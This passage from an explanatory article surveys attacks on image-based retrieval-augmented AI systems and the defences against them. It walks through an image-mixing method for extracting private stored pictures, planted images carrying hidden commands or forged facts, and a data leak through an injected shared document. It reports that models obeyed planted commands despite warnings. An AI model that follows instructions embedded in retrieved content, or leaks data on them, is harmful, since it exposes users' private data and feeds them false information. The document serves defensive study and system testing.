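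query image = α × (attacker's own image) + (1 − α) × (image already copied)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of the two images in the mixture. With CLIP and similar models, the mixture's embedding tends to lie between those of the two originals. Suppose the attacker has already copied a stored picture with the embedding (1, 0) and owns an image with the embedding (0, 1). The collection also contains picture B at (0.6, 0.8) and picture C at (−0.28, 0.96). Submitting the copied picture would retrieve its original again, and submitting the attacker's own image would retrieve C, with a similarity of 0.96. An equal mixture has an embedding close to (0.71, 0.71) and retrieves B, with a similarity of 0.99, which neither image would have retrieved alone.

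After each query, the attacker checks whether the returned picture is new. Copied pictures that lead to new ones remain likely to be used in later mixtures, while those that produce duplicates gradually drop out.

Jica and colleagues ran 2,500 queries on each of three collections, using CLIP as the retriever and testing two image generators. The table shows how many different stored pictures the attack retrieved and how many of those the generator copied, by two measures. One is based on matching local features, such as corners and edges. The stricter one requires more than 80% of the pixels to be nearly the same.

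| Collection | Generator | Retrieved | Copied, by features | Copied, by pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79,793 radiology images | Lumina | 999 | 611 | 103 |
| 79,793 radiology images | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 909 | 593 | 264 |
| 10,537 document scans | Lumina | 923 | 208 | 141 |
| 10,537 document scans | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 1,043 | 566 | 318 |
| 14,154 web images | Lumina | 748 | 257 | 23 |
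| 14,154 web images | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 631 | 416 | 98 |

Mixing images made a large difference. When each query used only one of the attacker's own images, 2,500 queries retrieved 263 radiology images, 187 document scans and 354 web images.

The 611 copied radiology images are less than 1% of that collection, and longer attacks become less efficient. The last 500 queries found only a fifth to a third as many new pictures as the first 500. But an attacker doesn't need the whole archive to breach patients' privacy. (The images in the experiment came from published medical literature, so no patient's privacy was at risk.)

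The figure of 611 is also an upper limit, because the feature measure sometimes matches unrelated pictures. The researchers give its false-match rate as 5.2% to 12.7% in one place and as one to two pairs in ten in another. The pixel measure almost never matches unrelated pictures, but it misses copies that a person would recognise.

Document scans are harder to copy usefully than the table suggests, because large areas of white background make pixels match easily. Lumina often reproduced a page's layout but turned its words into illegible noise, so a stolen page from the water company's manual might look right but not show the torque value. Gemini made better copies of documents, though it often copied the user's image instead of the stored one.

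The attack worked almost as well with the instruction in the image as with it in the typed request. In shorter runs of 500 queries per collection, it copied 585 different pictures with the image instruction and 607 with the typed one. Liu and colleagues found a much larger difference, perhaps because they told the models to distrust the source and the command conflicted with the user's question. In IMMRAG, the user supplies the image, and the typed request doesn't ask for anything incompatible.

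Jica and colleagues claim that the same image would also work if an innocent user submitted it, for example after receiving it as an attachment or finding it in a shared collection. They did not test this. In that case, the attacker would no longer see the results and so could not choose better mixtures. The copied picture would also go to the user, so the attacker would need another way to obtain it.

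The claim is even weaker for an image planted in the searched collection. The tested systems retrieved only one picture per query, so if they retrieved the planted one, the generator would have no other stored picture to copy. An instruction to copy another picture might work if a system retrieved several.

The researchers also built the systems themselves, without filters, so the results don't show whether IMMRAG would work on a protected commercial service. Text filters would miss the instruction only if the operator did not also check images, which the study assumes without testing.

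### Finding out whether a picture is in the collection

A user may be able to learn that a system holds a particular picture without extracting a copy. *ImageAuditor* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for copyright holders who suspect that a company has taken their images from the web. The test uses ordinary text queries and doesn't require planting anything in the collection.

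Each query has two parts. One part is optimised to retrieve the picture in question if the collection contains it. The other makes the generator describe or imitate what it has retrieved. The auditor then measures how similar the output is to the original picture. If ρ is the probability that the query retrieves a picture that is in the collection, then

P(score, if present) = ρ × P(score, if retrieved) + (1 − ρ) × P(score, if not retrieved)

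An absent picture cannot be retrieved, so only the last distribution applies to it. The test therefore works only if ρ is high and retrieving the picture clearly changes the output. These two conditions closely resemble the retrieval and generation conditions for a planted image.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether they could detect which pictures were in a system's collection. They tried question-answering systems built on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, and others that generate pictures. With four queries per picture, a randomly chosen picture from the collection scored higher than a randomly chosen absent one in more than 80% of comparisons. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of absent pictures, the test detected around half of those present.

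A positive result is more reliable when a larger share of the tested pictures is in the collection. Suppose a pump manufacturer tests 1,000 of its manual pages and the water company's assistant holds 100 of them. The test would correctly flag about 50 of those and wrongly flag about 45 of the others. If the assistant held 500 of the pages, the test would correctly flag about 250 and wrongly flag only 25.

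## Defences at each stage of the pipeline

An operator can stop a planted image before the system stores it, while it is in the index, when the system retrieves it, or after the generator receives it. Defences up to retrieval lower the probability that the generator receives the image. Later defences lower the probability that the generator does what the attacker wants once it has the image. The attack's success rate is the product of these two probabilities, so halving both would cut it to a quarter, provided that the defences fail on different images. A realistic forged page could pass all of these defences because nothing about it looks unusual.

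### Controlling who can add images

The most direct defence is to restrict who can add images to the knowledge base. The water company could require an engineer to approve any page that gives a torque value, and keep suppliers' bulletins in a separate collection. A bulletin in that collection can't outrank the manual in ordinary searches, whether it contains a command or a false number.

The system can also keep a provenance record of where each image came from and who approved it. If the record includes a hash (a short code computed from the file), the system can detect any later change, so an insider can't quietly replace an approved page. But a matching hash confirms only that the file is the one somebody approved, not that the torque value in it is correct.

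OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications has an entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. It advises operators to accept data only from verified sources, check the knowledge base regularly for hidden content, control access to different parts of it, and keep tamper-proof logs of retrievals. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, gives similar advice for medical image collections and adds that a clinician or another trusted source should confirm retrieved evidence before it can affect an important diagnosis. Neither OWASP nor Promptfoo provides measurements to support its advice.

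Operators can also apply access rules at retrieval. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists AC-RAG, which enforces detailed authorisation rules for retrieved knowledge. Rules about who may read a page protect confidential material, but they do little against planted images unless the operator also limits who may add pages.

If the manufacturer really raises the torque to 85 newton metres, technicians will keep getting the old value until someone approves the new page. A reviewer who doesn't know the right value may also approve a forged page.

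### Scanning images for commands and tampering

A scanner can examine each image on arrival. The simplest kind runs OCR and passes the words to a text filter, which could catch the supplier's line about spare parts but would miss NVIDIA's wordless picture puzzles. A vision-language model can examine the picture itself, but it costs more to run, and a command in the image may work on it too.

False evidence is harder to detect. According to *CleanBase* (2026), a study of text, detectors that examine one document at a time often rely on finding explicit instructions, which a malicious document may not contain. The caption check in Liang and colleagues' tests blocked fewer than a quarter of the edited photographs.

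Ha and colleagues instead tried detectors that look for signs of tampering. One measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Another used feature squeezing, which simplifies an image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and checks whether the model's output changes sharply. Neither detected any planted entries. The researchers also calibrated a method that examined image and text together so that it flagged 5% of more than 50,000 genuine entries. It found no planted entries either, although flagging 5% of entries at random would have caught about one in 20 of them.

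The scanner also needs to scan the same pixels that the generator receives. The hidden text in Trail of Bits' pictures appears only when a program shrinks them, so OCR on the original file would find nothing. An operator can shrink each image once, scan that copy, and use it for both retrieval and generation. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image that the model receives. The provider of a commercial generator may resize the image again without the operator knowing.

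### Why most alarms are false

Planted images are rare, so even an accurate scanner flags mostly genuine ones. In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 images, 10 of them planted, a scanner that detects 90% of planted images and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones would flag 9 planted images and about 1,000 genuine ones.

| Images | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 9 | 1 |
| Genuine | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

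Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. Checking every alarm at two minutes per image would take staff about 34 hours, and one planted image would still be in the collection.

These are averages. If the scanner's errors are independent, the probability that at least one planted image gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

One image may be enough if it answers the torque question. Near-identical images would probably all pass or all fail, so an attacker gains more by varying them.

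Provenance records make scanning more practical. If all ten planted images are among 2,000 that came from outside the company, the operator can scan only those. The same scanner would still catch nine, but with about 20 false alarms instead of 1,000.

### Looking for hubs in the index

An image that ranks high for thousands of unrelated questions can be detected from the search results, even if its pixels look normal. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that looks for such images, called hubs. It runs 10,000 sample queries, records which items appear in the top 20, and gives more weight to higher ranks.

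The scanner then divides each item's distance from the median count by the median of those distances. Suppose five pages appear for 2, 3, 3, 4 and 200 queries. The median is 3, and the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 197. The median distance is 1, so the last page scores 197. An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would give it only 2.0, because the extreme count raises both.

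A second measure shows whether an item appears for questions on many subjects. It is close to 1 when the appearances are spread evenly over all subjects and close to 0 when they are concentrated in one. Hubs built for all queries scored 0.92, and hubs built for one subject scored 0.06.

The researchers planted 10 general hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. The ten most suspicious items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. (In one passage, the paper claims full detection when staff review 0.1% of the collection. That is only six items, so they can't include ten hubs.)

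Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. In a test with 15 harmless general hubs, none of the 10 targeted hubs appeared in the top 10 results of a scan over all queries. When the researchers used only queries on the targeted subject, they found all 10. The water company would therefore need to run separate scans for subjects such as pump bolts and valve seals.

Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary text passages to estimate the number of false alarms. The 1,000 most suspicious all scored below 10, while planted hubs in the smaller tests had scored 13 to 17. A threshold of 10 might save staff a lot of work, but the two sets of scores come from different collections. The planted hubs were also vectors optimised directly in the embedding space. An attacker who has to change the pixels of a real image might not be able to produce such extreme vectors.

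Hub detection reduces how often universal images are retrieved, though newer page retrievers already resist these images fairly well. It doesn't help with the supplier's bulletin, which, like a genuine bulletin, appears almost only for questions about P-40 bolts.

The same scanner looks for near-duplicates, because an attacker may plant several copies of a hub. A company could also use duplicate checks to detect false evidence. A forged manual page that changes 45 to 85 would have almost the same embedding as the original, so a program could find the pair, compare their numbers and report the change. It would also report every genuine new edition, so someone would have to decide which page is right.

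### Training the retriever to resist planted images

*DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes how the retriever embeds images and text, whereas scanners leave the retriever as it is. It adds a few trainable vectors to each layer of a CLIP retriever without changing the rest of the model. A simulated attacker keeps producing new planted items against the current version, and training adjusts the vectors to rank those items lower.

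The main part of the loss resembles CLIP's:

loss = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) )

Here s⁺ is the query's similarity to a genuine relevant item, and the s⁻ values are its similarities to other items, including the newly planted ones. Another part of the loss penalises changes to the embeddings of genuine items and queries, so ordinary searches should keep working.

In one test, planted items had an average similarity of 0.68 to the queries before training, compared with 0.67 for the genuine collection. After training, the averages fell to 0.53 for planted items and 0.64 for genuine ones. With one item of each kind at these averages and the paper's temperature of 0.07, the genuine item's share in the loss formula would rise from 0.46 to 0.83, and the loss would fall from 0.77 to 0.19.

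The table shows results for three attacks. The first two rows use PoisonedEye, the only attack simulated during training. The third row uses Ha and colleagues' attack on all queries, and the last uses *Poisoned-MRAG*.

| Test | Planted item first, before | Planted item first, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Same answer as without an attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
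| Places365 | 82.30% | 6.71% | 81.15% | 6.66% | 93.18% |
| ImageNet | 71.40% | 4.40% | 62.67% | 4.40% | 95.40% |
| WebQA | 73.00% | 0.28% | 87.00% | 0.64% | 80.21% |
| InfoSeek | 100.00% | 18.00% | 60.00% | 12.00% | 70.00% |

The defence also worked against attacks it had not been trained on. On InfoSeek, however, 30% of answers still differed from those the system gave with a clean knowledge base. The average time per query rose from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds, although the paper describes the overhead as negligible.

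The generator in these tests received the retrieved items' captions, not their images. The results are therefore good evidence about retrieval, but they don't show whether a generator follows instructions in a retrieved image or relies on its content.

Liu, Lai and colleagues argue that an irrelevant planted item with altered pixels scores high because the encoder is sensitive to small pixel changes, so reducing that sensitivity lowers the score. This defence provides no basis for ranking a forged torque table lower, because the table scores high for being about P-40 bolts.

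### More results and agreement between sources

Rerankers have the same limitation, because they also score relevance. Giving the generator more pages at least gives it a chance to detect contradictions between them. Extra pages removed the effect of Shereen and colleagues' optimised image but only slightly reduced the effect of Liang and colleagues' edited photographs, so extra pages help against false evidence mainly when they contain the right answer.

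A system can also look for agreement explicitly. Xiang, Wu and colleagues, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers. In a simple vote, one planted passage can change only one answer. If four pages give 45 newton metres and the supplier's bulletin gives 85, the correct value wins four to one. Xiang and colleagues can prove that their method withstands a limited number of malicious passages, but they tested it on text.

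For the water company, this protection depends on how many independent sources it has. If only one manual page gives the torque, one forged bulletin produces a tie and two outvote it. It would be safer to give each source one vote, however many pages it supplies. Twenty editions of a manual would count as one source, since they could all repeat the same misprint.

*DenialRAG* (2026), another text study, tests this method and two others that compare retrieved passages with what the model learned in training. That training probably covered nothing about the P-40's bolts, so the comparison wouldn't help here. On subjects the training did cover, the model might reject a genuine update. All these defences also leave the planted item in the knowledge base, where another question can retrieve it.

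### Isolating retrieved items from one another

When a generator processes several documents as one sequence, each can affect how the model represents those that follow. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) presents SDAG, a method that blocks this influence between retrieved documents. In tests on text, SDAG substantially lowered attack success, especially when combined with other defences.

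Each page image needs to be isolated as a whole, because a vision encoder can spread a command's effect beyond the line that contains it. Isolating pages from each other would prevent the bulletin from changing how the model represents the manual page, but the model could still use the bulletin's false number in its answer.

Luo, Feng and colleagues published IRAG, a defence designed for image collections, in 2026. According to Liu, Lai and colleagues, it checks whether images match their text and separates hazardous items across several references for each query. They point out that it needs redundant references, which the water company lacks if only one page gives the torque. It also adds work to every query. A forged bulletin whose caption repeats its false value would pass the matching check.

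Images and text can also come from sources of unequal quality. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) frames the problem as a choice between trusting the text, the images, both or neither. A service note typed by the company's engineer might deserve more trust than an unsigned photograph, but the system can only take this into account if someone recorded where each came from.

### Ranking instructions by source

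Once a command reaches the generator, the model should give it less authority than the system prompt and the user's question. The simplest method is to mark retrieved content as untrusted and tell the model to ignore instructions inside it. *MINE* (2026) points out that this warning competes with the planted instruction for the model's attention. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen still obeyed most replacement commands in page images despite a warning in the system prompt.

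Training can make the ranking more reliable. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes StruQ, which supplies the user's instructions and external data through separate channels so that the model can learn to take instructions from only one of them. However, *CleanBase* notes that models trained this way remain vulnerable to strong attacks and that operators can't apply the training to closed models that don't support it. Jica and colleagues expect similar training on images to reduce visual prompt injection but did not test it.

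Neither warnings nor training would stop the model from repeating a false torque value, and Pictionary can't protect pages that are already images. Another defence is to remove whatever the question doesn't need. *MINE* selects the parts of the retrieved text most relevant to the user's query, without trying to recognise attacks. A page-image system might similarly crop the manual page to its torque table, which would remove a command at the foot of the page. But cropping could also remove a warning or a unit that the technician needs, and an attacker could put the command in the table instead.

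### Limiting what the system can do

The last defences limit the damage if the generator obeys a planted command. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that answers torque questions needs to read manuals, but not to send emails or place orders.

Habler and colleagues cite GeminiJack, a text-based attack demonstrated by Noma Security, in which one shared Google document with hidden instructions led Google's AI search to leak months of private emails and documents. The leak required an assistant that could both read the planted document and access the private data.

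In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends using ordinary software to enforce limits, because prompt injection may never be fully preventable. For example, a model that processes emails from outsiders shouldn't have access to privileged tools. Under the same rule, any model that reads suppliers' images would have no access to the water company's purchasing system.

If the company wants an assistant that can both read bulletins and order parts, it can divide the work between two models, as in CaMeL, another design that *InceptionRAG* describes. A protected model plans the steps from the user's request, and a restricted model reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information those steps need. Suppose a technician asks the assistant to find the P-40's bolt size and order 12 bolts from the approved supplier. The protected model sets the steps before the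 restricted model reads a bulletin, so a line in the bulletin can't add a second order. A false bolt size could still pass through as data, and the assistant would order the wrong bolts.

The company could add a confirmation step before each order. NVIDIA recommends explicit confirmation for sensitive actions, along with monitoring, rate limits and a way to undo changes. Confirmation works best when the person can check the order against an independent source. A screen that only shows "Order 12 bolts, size M16?" won't help a technician who is relying on the assistant for the size. With a link to the source page, the technician can at least check it. Frequent confirmation requests also encourage people to approve without reading.

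Systems that answer with pictures can compare the output with the retrieved images and block near-copies. Jica and colleagues suggest this as a defence against theft from private collections. It works however the attacker words or hides the instruction, but it would also stop a doctor with a legitimate reason from seeing a comparable earlier scan.

An assistant that searches several times before answering needs tighter limits. *SoK* (2026) observes that each search gives planted content another chance to reach the model. If each search independently carried a 2% risk of a successful attack, the risk over ten searches would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

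### How to test a system

A useful test covers the whole pipeline and also shows which part failed. For text from social websites, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, provide a test kit that runs from ingestion to the answer. It reports successful attacks, changes in the planted item's rank, answer quality and delay. An operator of an image-based system could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the knowledge base and add harmless test images to the copy. Some should contain commands, such as one to add a marker to the answer, and others false facts.
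2. Keep the genuine pages that answer the test questions. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) deliberately builds its knowledge base from different cases than its queries, so that the answers aren't simply in the collection. That suits a search for similar scans, but a test of the maintenance assistant needs the true torque page as competition.
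3. Write each question in several ways, preferably with help from people who haven't seen the answer page.
4. Record how often each test image reaches the top k. Then put it into the generator's context by hand, together with the other pages that the search returned, and record how often the attack works.
5. Run the complete system, and compare the end-to-end rate with the product of the two separate rates. A large difference suggests that the images that rank high are unusually persuasive or unusually weak.
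6. Let the testers try again after they learn how the defence works. Chang and colleagues could reliably bypass existing defences for text by adapting their attack.
7. Repeat the questions without any planted images, and record correct answers, refusals, false alarms and response time.

The last step matters because a system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose that attackers target 10 of every 1,000 questions, and a defence cuts their success rate from 30% to 3% but lowers the share of other questions answered correctly from 90% to 80%. It would prevent about three successful attacks and lose about 99 correct answers. The company might still accept that if most of the lost answers become refusals rather than wrong answers, since a technician who gets no answer can open the manual, while one who gets a false torque value may damage the pump.

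The number of trials limits what a good result can show. If none of 20 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 independent trials without a success. Rewordings of one question about one bulletin wouldn't count as independent trials.
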